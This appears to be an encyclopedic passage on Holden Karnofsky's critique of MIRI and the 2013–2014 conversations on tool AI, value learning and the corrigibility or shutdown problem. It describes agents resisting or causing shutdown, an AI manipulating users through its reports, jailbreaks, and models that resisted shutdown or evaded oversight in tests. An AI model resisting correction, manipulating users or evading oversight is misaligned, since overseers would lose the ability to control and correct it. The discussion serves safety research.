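# Holden Karnofsky's conversations with MIRI, 2013–2014, and the funding decisions that followed

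## GiveWell, the Singularity Institute and the 2012 critique

Between August 2013 and early 2014, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, held a series of conversations about the long-term future, artificial intelligence and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder, represented MIRI in the main conversations. Karnofsky was by then advising Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, so his opinion of MIRI could affect a good deal of funding. The participants published edited versions of most of what they said. The argument was already several years old, and Karnofsky had set out his side at length in May 2012.

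In 2012, GiveWell found charities for ordinary donors, mainly in global health. *Holden Karnofsky on Transparent Research Analyses* (Muehlhauser 2013) reports that about $9.6 million in donations followed its recommendations that year, and that it traditionally looked for charities that were proven, cost-effective and scalable. A newer project, GiveWell Labs (later Open Philanthropy, and since 2025 Coefficient Giving), looked at causes where that kind of proof does not exist. Karnofsky told Muehlhauser that GiveWell judged these causes by whether they were important, tractable and uncrowded.

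MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Its aim was Friendly AI, its term for a very capable AI whose goals stay good for people even as it changes itself. Much of its work in 2012 was movement-building. It ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and its staff wrote for Less Wrong, a community blog on rationality that Yudkowsky had started.

Many Less Wrong readers also followed GiveWell, and they kept asking it to evaluate the institute. In emails that Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) published, Karnofsky wrote a mock dialogue to show how this felt to him around 2009. In it, GiveWell announces that it has found ways to save lives. A composite Less Wrong reader replies that he ignores the recommendations because future people have value. Karnofsky, baffled, agrees that they do, but says he knows nothing about existential risk, the risk that humanity permanently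 loses most of its potential. The reader then asks about MIRI.

Karnofsky answered such requests on 29 June 2010 in a GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit* (2010), where he referred to an earlier comment outlining his reasons. He wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame many people laughed off the discussion, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor. He admitted that he knew the subject only from two blogs and conversations with Michael Vassar, the institute's president. On 6 January 2012 he told a commenter that he still held these views and that the institute had been unwilling to specify what it would do with more money.

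### The critique of May 2012

Karnofsky (2012) published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* only on Less Wrong, because he thought everyone who cared would see it there. The arguments were his own, but GiveWell as a whole supported the decision not to recommend the institute. The people who read his draft included Tuna and Dario Amodei, who joined the longest of the later conversations.

He began by restating the institute's case, since he knew of no short official version. Someone may build an AI vastly more intelligent than people within 20 to 100 years. It will probably have a utility function, which is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. It will also be powerful enough to reshape the world to raise that score. Most possible utility functions leave out what people value, so the default result is catastrophe. Someone must therefore work out in advance how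 to write a friendly utility function.

In his first objection, Karnofsky assumed that the institute had built such an AI and had a formal argument that its utility function was friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% once the AI was switched on. The formal definition might fail to capture the values its programmers had in mind, or it might capture them perfectly and the values might turn out disastrous in a way nobody foresaw. Or the values might be fine and the AI's model of the world wrong, with the flaw emerging only after the AI had changed a great deal. He quoted Wei Dai, a Less Wrong commenter, who drew a comparison with cryptography, where researchers still find errors in security proofs after decades of practice. By the institute's own reasoning, a small error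 was enough for disaster, and its plan allowed no experiment first. Karnofsky conceded that he had no tight argument for the 90% figure, which rested on an intuition that complex plans usually fail without feedback.

The second objection became the best known. Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called tool AI. It would work out options and display them for a person to choose from, but would not act on them itself. His example was Google Maps, which considers several routes to a destination, scores each one on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The user can change the settings to see another route, and decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky argued that the program is not trying to maximise any overall quantity in the world, and so has no reason to trick the user.

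He then generalised. Let D be a fixed body of data and P the quantity of interest. A tool and an agent share their first step, which is to calculate the action A that would make P largest, given D:

A* = argmax P(A, D)

Agents and tools differ in the second step. An agent executes A*, while a tool reports A*, the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and other actions that also score well. Programmers can write the second step either way if they can separate the calculation from the execution, and Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software allowed that separation. He distinguished tool AI from oracle AI, which only answers questions. He thought the institute's writers pictured an oracle as an agent locked in a box or given a carefully designed motivation to be helpful, whereas his tool had no motivations.

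If he was right, much of the institute's programme was unnecessary, because people could use a very capable tool to study how to make a safe agent and to test their answers. He expected three objections. The first was that powerful AI will come from programs that rewrite themselves, which must end in an agent. He answered that such a process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. The second was that gathering data is itself a kind of action. He answered that a tool takes its data as given and can recommend collecting more. The third was that people racing for power will build agents anyway. He accepted that they might, but doubted that anyone so reckless would slow down to apply a theory of friendliness. He thought security measures were a better defence.

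His third objection was that the institute's theory depended on many specific things coming true. It would matter only if AI arrived in something like a discrete jump and had separate goals that somebody could specify. More specialised programs might transform the world first, or help people prepare so well that earlier theory became useless. Good behaviour might also come with competence. As far as he knew, the programmers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, could judge its intelligence only by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. Karnofsky thought there was a greater than 90% chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would end up seeming meaningless or unimportant.

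The first two objections imply that the institute's work makes things worse, because it encourages people to build agents, while the third implies that the work does nothing. Karnofsky combined them by saying that the work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would raise the risk of extinction.

Karnofsky also had doubts about the organisation itself, which were perhaps more important to a donor. The institute's work had no track record, so a donor had to bet on its people. He found few impressive endorsements. Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil supported it, but he had seen no statement from either that agreed with its specific views. It had avoided testing its abilities, for example by building something commercially useful. Its supporters seemed to credit it with superior rationality because of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays. Karnofsky had read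 most of them and enjoyed them, but he compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which don't show whether the author can play. Staff appeared to spend most of their time on things other than AI theory. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. He also praised the staff's sincerity and thought the new leadership was a step forward.

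Many supporters had told him that none of this mattered, because the stakes were so large that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's mugging, the argument that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should outweigh everything else. He did not object to small probabilities as such. In the comments on his 2010 GiveWell post, he had said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number. He objected to cases where nobody has any real sense of the probability and the argument for paying depends on people being unable to assign a low enough figure. Nick Beckstead, who later joined some of the conversations, replied in the same comments that one can often be confident that a probability is above some floor, say one in a million, without an exact estimate. That is a fair reply about the size of a risk,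 but it helps less with the chance that a particular charity will reduce the risk, which was the figure Karnofsky said he lacked.

Despite his criticisms, Karnofsky called reducing the risk of human extinction a relatively high-potential area and said GiveWell Labs would investigate it. He advised donors committed to the cause to put money into a fund for later grants, and thought withholding money from the institute would probably serve its mission better than donating. He also promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorised reply.

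### What the institute conceded and contested

The institute's reply ran to 13,940 words in three texts, which Muehlhauser identified as official in the comments under his main reply. He had conceded a lot before the critique appeared, in a comment on the draft that Karnofsky published. Muehlhauser wrote that some of the complaints were correct, especially those about the institute's past organisational competence, and that others were incorrect but the institute had never answered them clearly in writing. He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group.

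Muehlhauser was harsher about the institute's management than Karnofsky was. In a comment below Karnofsky's post, he wrote that a donor database, a strategic plan and basic bookkeeping were all in *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and that money had not been the barrier to many of them. He had become executive director only in November 2011, and said most of these improvements were recent. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) also agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it lacked impressive endorsements and had not tried very hard to get them, and that he and his staff had often overestimated their own rationality. He defended the movement-building, arguing that a research team needed a few million dollars a year and a pool of talented people who cared, and that the institute had neither. Nate Soares (posting as So8res), who later succeeded Muehlhauser,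 cited the 2012 critique as a guide to the old institute's "obvious mistakes".

The institute conceded almost nothing about AI itself. Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard and added further ways it could fail, but held that not trying was worse. The first objection therefore had force only if tool AI offered a better route. Yudkowsky addressed that question in a separate post, where he mainly attacked the step Karnofsky had treated as routine, the report to the user. He argued that an AI far better than people at planning will produce plans that people cannot check. It might propose a DNA sequence that makes a protein to cure cancer, and nobody could verify by inspection that the protein folds as predicted. Somebody then has to define mathematically what counts as a good explanation. If the program ranks its reports by accuracy, it can choose a grim forecast that comes true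 because the user believes it. If it ranks them by how well things turn out, it can choose a falsehood that leads the user to do what it scores highly. He said that finding such traps was the job of a Friendly AI specialist, so a tool would need the same experts as an agent.

He also disputed that software normally waits for approval, since computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without it. He thought it unfair to fault the institute for not discussing tool AI when none of the field's leading figures had treated it as the obvious answer either. On the 90% chance of disaster, he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance what the careful experts would miss.

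Yudkowsky's point about the report weakens the claim that a tool has no reason to mislead. It doesn't settle whether a tool would still be much safer than an agent, or whether the institute had the experts in question. Muehlhauser answered the third objection with the same broad idea of expertise. He argued that the institute did not need to predict how AI would arrive, because it wanted specialists who could judge any design, and its case did not depend on a sudden jump. The two sides agreed about the logic of tiny probabilities, but Muehlhauser denied that the probability was tiny.

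Karnofsky replied in the comments on Muehlhauser's post that a group with a broader mission must meet a higher standard. He argued that donors can judge a group with one narrow technical task by its results, but a group that proposes to handle AI risk in general is asking them to trust its overall quality. He had not seen enough to give the group that trust.

### The conversations of 2013 and 2014

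The later exchanges varied a good deal in form, and three of them lacked at least one of Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky.

- On 19 August 2013 Karnofsky discussed flow-through effects, the indirect and long-run consequences of doing good now, with Beckstead, Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman and Robert Wiblin. This was a phone call, and Jeff Kaufman's *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013) is a transcript of it. Shulman was then a MIRI research fellow; neither Muehlhauser nor Yudkowsky took part. According to MIRI's *Effective Altruism and Flow-Through Effects* (2013), everyone seemed to want more research on the subject, but it might prove intractable, and GiveWell would work on other things for the time being.
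- On 25 August 2013 Muehlhauser published a five-question interview with Karnofsky on how GiveWell makes its research transparent.
- On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt debated MIRI's strategy. The transcript that MIRI published runs to 62 pages.
- On 16 January 2014 Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed existential risk, in the 41 pages of MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014).
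- On 21 January 2014 Muehlhauser and Steinhardt talked without Karnofsky, about research directions and how MIRI communicates. MIRI (2014) published 6 pages.
- In early 2014 Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky argued by email about giving with the far future in mind, an exchange announced in Muehlhauser's *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky about Future-Oriented Philanthropy* (2014). Beckstead, in *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead*, later published a follow-up in which he joined them.

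Karnofsky called the October meeting. At the start of the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he explains that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often agreed among themselves that MIRI's strategy was bad, and that he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why.

The five people in that room have since moved a long way, several of them closer together:

- Karnofsky, then co-CEO of GiveWell, went on to lead Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI developer Anthropic, where, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he helps design its Responsible Scaling Policy.
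- Muehlhauser left the top job at MIRI in 2015 for Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead grantmaking on AI governance.
- Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at MIRI, is still there, and in 2025 published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares.
- Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, became a professor at Berkeley and co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems.
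- Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, is chief executive of Anthropic.

MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcripts of the October conversation and both January conversations for clarity and length, and to keep some content private. The emails carry a warning that Karnofsky and colleagues edited them heavily and may have introduced errors of continuity. The transcripts and emails are good evidence of what each person was willing to stand behind, but weaker evidence of their exact words.

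Karnofsky wrote the published summary of the 16 January conversation, and Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky edited it. For the October summary, Steinhardt drafted a list of disagreements, and Yudkowsky objected that it worded several of his views badly. Steinhardt kept his own statements and set Yudkowsky's versions beside them, mostly unchanged, and Yudkowsky later tightened his. Muehlhauser then circulated the text to all five participants, and MIRI published it once everyone was content, after dropping a couple of points whose wording they could not agree on.

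## The October 2013 dispute over how safe AI could be built

The meeting of 27 October 2013 was about MIRI's strategy, but the participants spent much of it discussing how anyone could build a safe AI. Muehlhauser gave MIRI's position early in the transcript that MIRI published. He thought the quickest route to human-level AI was probably a large, untidy mixture of machine-learning programs, and that engineers who put safety first, like those who write autopilot software, would build something very different. Steinhardt instead saw a trade-off. He thought engineers could add safety late if they had done enough technical research on it beforehand, while building it in from the start would take less research but require persuading many more people to work that way.

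### Whether testing can give assurance

To find out how far MIRI's position went, Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system that had learned from data in a way nobody could follow in detail. He imagined Google releasing such a system within 10 or 20 years, about as good as the human visual cortex. Yudkowsky was basically happy with that, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and the module only supplied beliefs about the world. He worried about the parts that choose actions, and most of all about any part that decides how the AI rewrites itself, since an error there could change its purpose permanently. He wanted something close to proof at the core of the AI's reasoning, so that each rewrite would not bring a new chance of error. He did not want proofs about the outside world, which he thought logic described badly.

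Steinhardt suspected him of distrusting statistical guarantees altogether. Yudkowsky answered with a barrel. If the draws from it are independent, its contents never change and the first 1,000 draws succeed, he would trust the next one to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula that starts from complete ignorance of the failure rate, gives nearly the same figure. After n successes and no failures, the chance that the next draw fails is

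1 / (n + 2)

or 1 in 1,002 here. The guarantee covers only draws from the same barrel. An AI that becomes far more intelligent than people will have options it never had during testing, and it may have rewritten itself in the meantime. Yudkowsky called this a context change, and he doubted that testing alone could give even 90% confidence in such a system.

His example was an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it makes them happy. Once it is powerful enough to manufacture smiling faces directly, it covers everything with them. Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". Amodei found it strange that a system that could model people well enough to make them smile would have such a crude goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI had understood the difference between smiles and happiness all along, but that its programmers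 had not understood the AI because their only evidence was 10,000 occasions on which it behaved well.

Steinhardt's broader objection was that the world changes all the time, so an AI that could not cope with change would fail long before it became dangerous. Amodei likewise expected safety to correlate somewhat with whether an AI worked at all. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but said an AI could work without being safe. I think he had the stronger argument, at least on the smiling faces. Steinhardt's argument applies to faults that make an AI worse at pursuing its goal, and an AI that competently pursues the wrong goal has no such fault.

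In the January 2014 conversation that MIRI published, Steinhardt said it was no "slam-dunk" that people needed to prove systems safe. He preferred to start with existing systems and work up to harder ones, though he admitted that the hardest might need a different kind of work. Muehlhauser thought they would, because nobody could repeatedly test, switch off and adjust a self-improving AI. He suggested a compromise modelled on seL4, a small operating-system core that researchers had formally verified while leaving the software around it unverified. An AI might have a verified core for making decisions and use whatever methods worked for vision and movement.

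Developers have since taken the route that Muehlhauser expected and feared. Companies train large neural networks first for ability and then for good behaviour, and check them mainly by testing. None of the leading systems has the kind of verified core he described. They mostly do what users intend in situations that no tester foresaw, which is evidence for Steinhardt's view that competence brings some robustness. But users have found unusual prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get models to ignore their safety training. In a comment on Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Vojta Kovarik argued that current models do care about people's preferences and that the hard part is making powerful ones care robustly. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could prevent jailbreaks without extra filters. Yudkowsky had in mind a much larger change of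 context than a jailbreak, and good results on today's models can't rule it out.

### Whether an AI would learn values as it learns facts

Steinhardt then asked why values should be more fragile than beliefs. If an AI had the right meta-utility function, a rule by which it works out what its utility function should be, then what people value would be one more thing for it to learn about the world. Yudkowsky estimated that getting that rule right was 10% of the work, and that the other 90% was building the rest of the AI so that the rule kept working while the AI improved itself.

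He argued that evidence can expose errors in an AI's beliefs but not in its values. An AI that thinks objects fall upwards will make bad predictions, and the parts of it that still work can notice the error. If something alters a tenth of its utility function, no observation will contradict the altered part. "Reality doesn't bite back," he said. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips can learn everything about people and still have no reason to want anything else.

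The discussion then turned to natural categories, the groupings that a learner forms anyway because they help prediction. Yudkowsky's counterexample was whether Terri Schiavo was a person. Schiavo, who died in 2005, was an American woman in a persistent vegetative state whose family fought in court over whether to remove her feeding tube. Yudkowsky held that no prediction depends on the answer, since someone who knows all the medical facts can still draw the line in either place. Steinhardt replied that an AI would need the category to predict what people do. He said it would have concepts for everything people care about, but "there just won't be any connection that ties that to actions".

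Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would learn what people agree with, but said this would include every way of fooling them. Amodei thought the brain of a crack addict really differs from that of someone living a fulfilled life, and that anything dealing with people over a long period might need to know the difference. Steinhardt added that people agree to things for many reasons, including rational deliberation and emotional appeals. He said a good model would separate these reasons into perhaps a thousand concepts, one of which would be a person's actual desires. Yudkowsky replied by citing prospect theory, according to which losses hurt people more than equal gains please them. He said that to learn what someone really wants, he would first ask what they would choose without this bias, a question a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to ask.

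By this point, the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Both thought that a capable AI could predict people and that prediction alone would not make it benevolent. They still disagreed about whether the AI would already have the concept needed to make it benevolent, in a form that somebody could use.

Much of what Steinhardt predicted has since happened with language models. A system that has learned to predict human writing can tell flattery from honest advice and discuss both sides of the Schiavo case. Barnett argued that this should have made MIRI more optimistic. He said MIRI had expected difficulty both in obtaining an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones and in getting an AI to care about it. He was not claiming that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to fail to understand people. He thought GPT-4 was close to providing such a function, at about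 the level of an ordinary person's judgment, because anyone could ask it and read the answer.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict human approval. He said the complexity of human values mattered because someone had to get all of it into the AI's preferences, which was different from getting it into the AI's predictions. Another commenter on MIRI's side said that asking GPT-4 what is good was like dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answered. Others objected that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas designers could build a language model into the system whose decisions it judged.

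The October transcript supports part of each account. Yudkowsky said he was not worried about a superintelligence having an inaccurate picture of the world, so his later description of his view is fair. But he also expected commercial AI to stay "well below human levels of abstraction", and when Steinhardt said he knew of nobody working on the meta-utility problem, Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in 30 years. Both forecasts were wrong within about a decade. Companies now routinely train models on human judgements of their answers. Models trained this way also tend to flatter people, which shows why Yudkowsky worried about approval.

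Researchers still disagree about how an AI's concepts relate to its actions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their 2025 book, that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target, and that an AI probably won't acquire a preference just because its training data mention the concept. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticised the evidence for the book's case. Joe Carlsmith takes a position between the two in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with alien motives might refrain from seeking power, but calls it extremely dangerous to rely on that.

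Anthropic has tried to make the connection by writing the values down. On 21 January 2026 it published a constitution for its Claude models, which UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* describes as an 84-page document of about 23,000 words. This approach depends on the model already understanding the words, which is Steinhardt's half of the argument. As with the smiling faces, it is hard to tell from behaviour whether training on such a document gives a model those values or only teaches it to act as if it had them.

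### Tools, oracles and the importance of transparency

Karnofsky interrupted to say that everyone seemed to be assuming they would have to give an AI a utility function and "hit go". He expected many chances to test and learn first. He agreed that somebody would have to solve the philosophical problems, but thought they should do it in a laboratory with an advanced AI to experiment on. He thought the tool AI he had described in 2012, a planner modelled on Google Maps, would make the work orders of magnitude easier, and he put the odds of success without it at basically zero.

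According to MIRI's published summary, Yudkowsky replied that once the tools were good, progress might be too fast to leave time for this work, and that AIs helpful enough for it might not be safe. In the meeting he asked for a concrete design so that he could point out how it would kill its users.

Amodei offered a partial answer. Google Maps can work out a new route from wherever the driver is, so perhaps designers could keep an AI's stored memory small and limit how many rounds of advice it gave before they changed it. Yudkowsky thought this would fail for large projects, because if an AI designed an aircraft wing and, after a reset, designed the rest of the plane to fit, whatever had led it to manipulate people the first time would do so again. Amodei then suggested instead that the dangerous systems would be those whose plans took account of how people would react to the AI's own statements.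 Yudkowsky doubted that designers could keep an AI from reasoning about something so useful.

Steinhardt preferred to discuss an oracle, a program that would turn an English question into a formal query and look up the answer. Yudkowsky said a goal-free oracle might be possible, but would take 50 years of work beyond what Friendly AI required. He expected people and AIs to build powerful AI together, but thought a system without goals could not help with its own design, so human programmers would have to understand every part of it. Amodei and Steinhardt pointed out that compilers and proof assistants already help programmers without having goals. Yudkowsky's answer surprised Amodei, who had thought Yudkowsky's objection was that such an oracle was incoherent or unsafe, not that it would be too slow to build.

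Amodei and Yudkowsky came closest to agreement over an example about malaria. Someone asks an AI for a way to cure the disease, and its design for a protein laboratory also contains the beginnings of a second AI, labelled "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei thought people would catch this by asking for forecasts, since the world with the second AI would soon look very different from the world without it. Yudkowsky said they might, unless somebody had stopped the system from looking more than a year ahead in the belief that this made it safer. He compared the whole approach to whack-a-mole, because almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gain resources and avoid interference, and blocking one route leaves many others.

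Yudkowsky conceded that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because AIs were easier to see inside than he thought. Amodei called this question of transparency the "linchpin" of the debate. Karnofsky divided it into how hard transparency is and how much developers would want it. Yudkowsky was pessimistic about both, because researchers had always looked first for methods that worked and only later tried to understand them. Steinhardt thought getting a method to work and understanding it went together, since nobody can debug a program without some idea of what it is doing. Yudkowsky did not accept that the whole dispute was about transparency, and said more effort on it would not be enough by itself.

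Later developments have counted against both sides' views on tools and oracles. Language models that answer questions in ordinary English arrived without any theory of Friendly AI, which is hard to reconcile with the 50 years, although Yudkowsky could say that he meant something far more powerful. Karnofsky's version of the idea has not lasted either, because companies now sell the same models as agents that browse, write and run programs, and spend money. Max H, another commenter on Barnett's post, said that the agency of such systems lies in the software that runs a model over and over, not in the model itself. That fits Karnofsky's 2012 claim that programmers can separate the calculation from the action. But programmers can remove that separation as easily as they can make it, and companies have a reason to remove it because customers pay for agents.

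His laboratory, however, now exists. Researchers use AI models to write code, run experiments and look for faults in other models, including for safety research. Steinhardt's prediction that AIs below human level would have no huge effect on the development of later ones looks mistaken, since models now write much of the code at the companies that build their successors. Karnofsky was right that safety researchers would have much better tools than in 2013, but Yudkowsky's worry about time applies to those tools, because they also speed up the rest of AI research.

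Amodei's later writing is the most telling evidence on transparency. In 2013 he and Steinhardt thought it should not be too hard to examine an oracle's internal state. In his 2025 essay, *The urgency of interpretability*, he wrote that developers do not understand how their own systems work, a situation "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" (quoted in Reece, 2025). In the abstract, he is hopeful because researchers have found "features" inside models that correspond to concepts and "circuits" that perform steps of a computation. He suggests that something like an MRI scan for AI may be achievable, but warns that the abilities of AI are growing faster than the means of inspecting it. Yudkowsky described the order of events correctly, but he had not foreseen that models would do much of their reasoning in written language, which people can read. That written reasoning may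 still leave out what determined a model's answer.

### The shutdown button and the red blocks

Near the end, Yudkowsky offered a problem that an outside researcher might take up, which was to design an agent that keeps its shutdown button working as it rewrites itself. Steinhardt expected known techniques to solve it. He first proposed a wrapper that would run any program, check an input at regular intervals and halt if the input was ever a one. Yudkowsky objected that the wrapper was part of the machine and not of the mind running on it, so the mind would build itself another machine without the wrapper as soon as it could.

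Steinhardt then proposed building the rule into the agent, which would maximize utility subject to the constraint that it always shuts down when the signal comes. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine an agent that wants to build the highest possible stack of red blocks. Shutting down would leave the stack lower, so the agent has a reason to put a hand between a person and the button. This wouldn't break Steinhardt's rule, which covers only what happens after the signal. Steinhardt agreed that the agent would do this, and Yudkowsky told him to solve that problem.

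He was asking for an agent that reasons about consequences but has no incentive to interfere with the signal. As a first step, he would accept a simpler case where the signal is a light in the sky that the agent can't reach. The agent could still rewrite itself to ignore the light, and the task is to explain why it doesn't. In later versions, the agent would have to protect the button from stray lasers but not from people.

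Steinhardt accepted that the full problem mattered but would not have started there. He thought it depended on first working out how to describe an AI that reasons sensibly about a world that includes the AI itself. He also distrusted the picture of an AI as an expected utility maximiser. He would instead list the difficulties that block a solution to the full problem and choose one with few prerequisites. Yudkowsky replied that he had arrived at the shutdown button in this way, starting from Friendly AI.

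Yudkowsky and three co-authors later wrote a paper on the problem. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced it on 18 October 2014 as work on a new problem area called corrigibility. Yudkowsky had brought the problem to the meeting, so the paper is not evidence that the meeting changed MIRI's research. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. The paper sets five requirements: the agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, not prevent the press, not cause it, build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

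The paper considers an agent with two utility functions, U_N for normal work and U_S for shutting down. The obvious design scores outcomes by U_N if nobody presses the shutdown button and by U_S if somebody does. But this can give the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose the agent expects to stack ten red blocks, worth a point each. If shutting down earns two points, it will give up a few blocks to keep people away from the button. If shutting down earns 50, it will try to get somebody to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

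The authors then tried to make the agent indifferent. When someone presses the button, it receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

E stands for expected value. The correction makes the two cases equally good on average, so the agent will not give up anything to change the chance that the button is pressed. It shuts down when told to, but it fails in two other ways.

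The first failure is that the agent has no incentive to make its successors obey the button. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it will not sacrifice anything to make the machinery obey, because the correction cancels any loss it would suffer from disobedient machinery. The second is that the agent arranges its own shutdown whenever the news is bad. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. If the agent first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button goes unpressed only on heads, so the plan is worth 10 under the formula.

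Soares and colleagues also rejected the simplest fix, penalising the agent for deception or for blocking the button, because the agent would still have an incentive to deceive and would look for methods the penalty didn't cover. They compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. They left the problem open and said a solution might require abandoning utility maximisation, which was close to Steinhardt's complaint.

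Philosophers have since taken up the problem. Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses the shutdown button will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, concludes from his theorems that patience and the ability to discriminate among options, which make an agent useful, can also strengthen its incentive to interfere.

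Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the proof but doubts how much it shows about catastrophe. One of the proof's assumptions is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not the tampering itself. An agent might also want to respect people's wishes. His example is his dog, which would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when asked. He adds that designs meant to guarantee shutdown can make a model considerably less useful. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposes making shutdown the AI's goal, so that an AI that escapes control switches itself off. Such an AI would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein argues that this is a less serious problem than Soares and colleagues feared.

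Some AI models have resisted shutdown or evaded oversight in tests since 2025, though Thorstad thinks the evidence on shutdown is too limited to predict what they would do if a catastrophe were at stake. Nobody has yet shown that a capable agent can meet all five of the 2015 requirements at once. Steinhardt may still have been right about where to begin. Today's agents are not built around an explicit utility function, so what a proof about such an agent implies for them depends on how closely they come to behave like maximisers.

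## Who should do the research, and what a donor needs to know

On 27 October 2013, after discussing how to build a safe AI, the participants discussed who could work out how to do it. Yudkowsky thought civilisation was not handling the problem, so MIRI should gather a group of researchers and do the work itself. Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for that approach. In the transcript that Open Philanthropy published, he argued that it had to become "a field like string theory", with a large, decentralised community of brilliant academics whom Yudkowsky had not personally trained.

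Yudkowsky said he would like this plan more if he could see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without anybody learning to build an ordinary one five years earlier. Muehlhauser had the same worry about working in public, since knowing how to build a safe AI would also help people build an unsafe one. Karnofsky answered that people had sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology until they were ready, often with governments taking control of it. Muehlhauser accepted it was quite reasonable to ask how a nonprofit could finish before the rest of the world.

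The worry about working in public was partly right. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and several colleagues published a way to train an AI on human judgements of its behaviour. They meant it partly as safety research, and companies later used it to turn language models into popular products.

### Whether academics could do it

Karnofsky thought academics were brilliant once they had a problem but picked their problems somewhat randomly. In his view, they lacked cause neutrality, the habit of choosing problems according to how much good it would do to work on them. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one weakness of academics and said there were about five others like it.

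The only one he described at length was self-criticism. He said that people who design codes and security systems try to break their own designs, but people who propose designs for Friendly AI almost never do. His example was AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent that pursues reward. Few people looked at it and noticed that such an agent would kill its user to keep its own reward button pressed. Yudkowsky said that when he was starting out, he threw away about ten of his own theories before publishing one, which was also bad.

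Steinhardt replied that his adviser often scolded him for not criticising his own ideas enough, so at least one academic was skilled at self-criticism. Karnofsky pointed out that researchers who lack this skill can make up for it as a field by criticising each other. He expected the problem to go away once good people took Friendly AI seriously. Steinhardt added that nobody should judge newcomers by what they propose in their first 100 hours on the subject.

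Amodei said that Yudkowsky's evidence of his own unusual ability was circular. The evidence was that Yudkowsky thought well about Friendly AI and others did not, but the participants were debating whether Friendly AI, as Yudkowsky understood it, was a subject that good researchers ought to study. Amodei asked for an example from any other field, and Karnofsky said he had been making the same point. Yudkowsky gave no example. He said that he was not claiming to be special, and that he trusted his observation that people were not making progress more than any theory of why.

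Yudkowsky was probably right that people had little intelligent to say about Friendly AI, and Karnofsky and Amodei said they did not dispute it. But this could not show whether academics were unable to do the work or had not tried. Yudkowsky mentioned one case that favours Karnofsky's explanation. Benja Fallenstein had been working on the subject for many weeks, and Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if the skills were starting to develop.

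### Mathematicians and the Löbian obstacle

Muehlhauser was puzzled by the argument, because he spent much of his time trying to interest academics. Steinhardt thought the real disagreement was about which academics to approach and how to use them. MIRI held research workshops aimed at mathematicians, while Karnofsky wanted it to talk to people in Steinhardt's field, machine learning.

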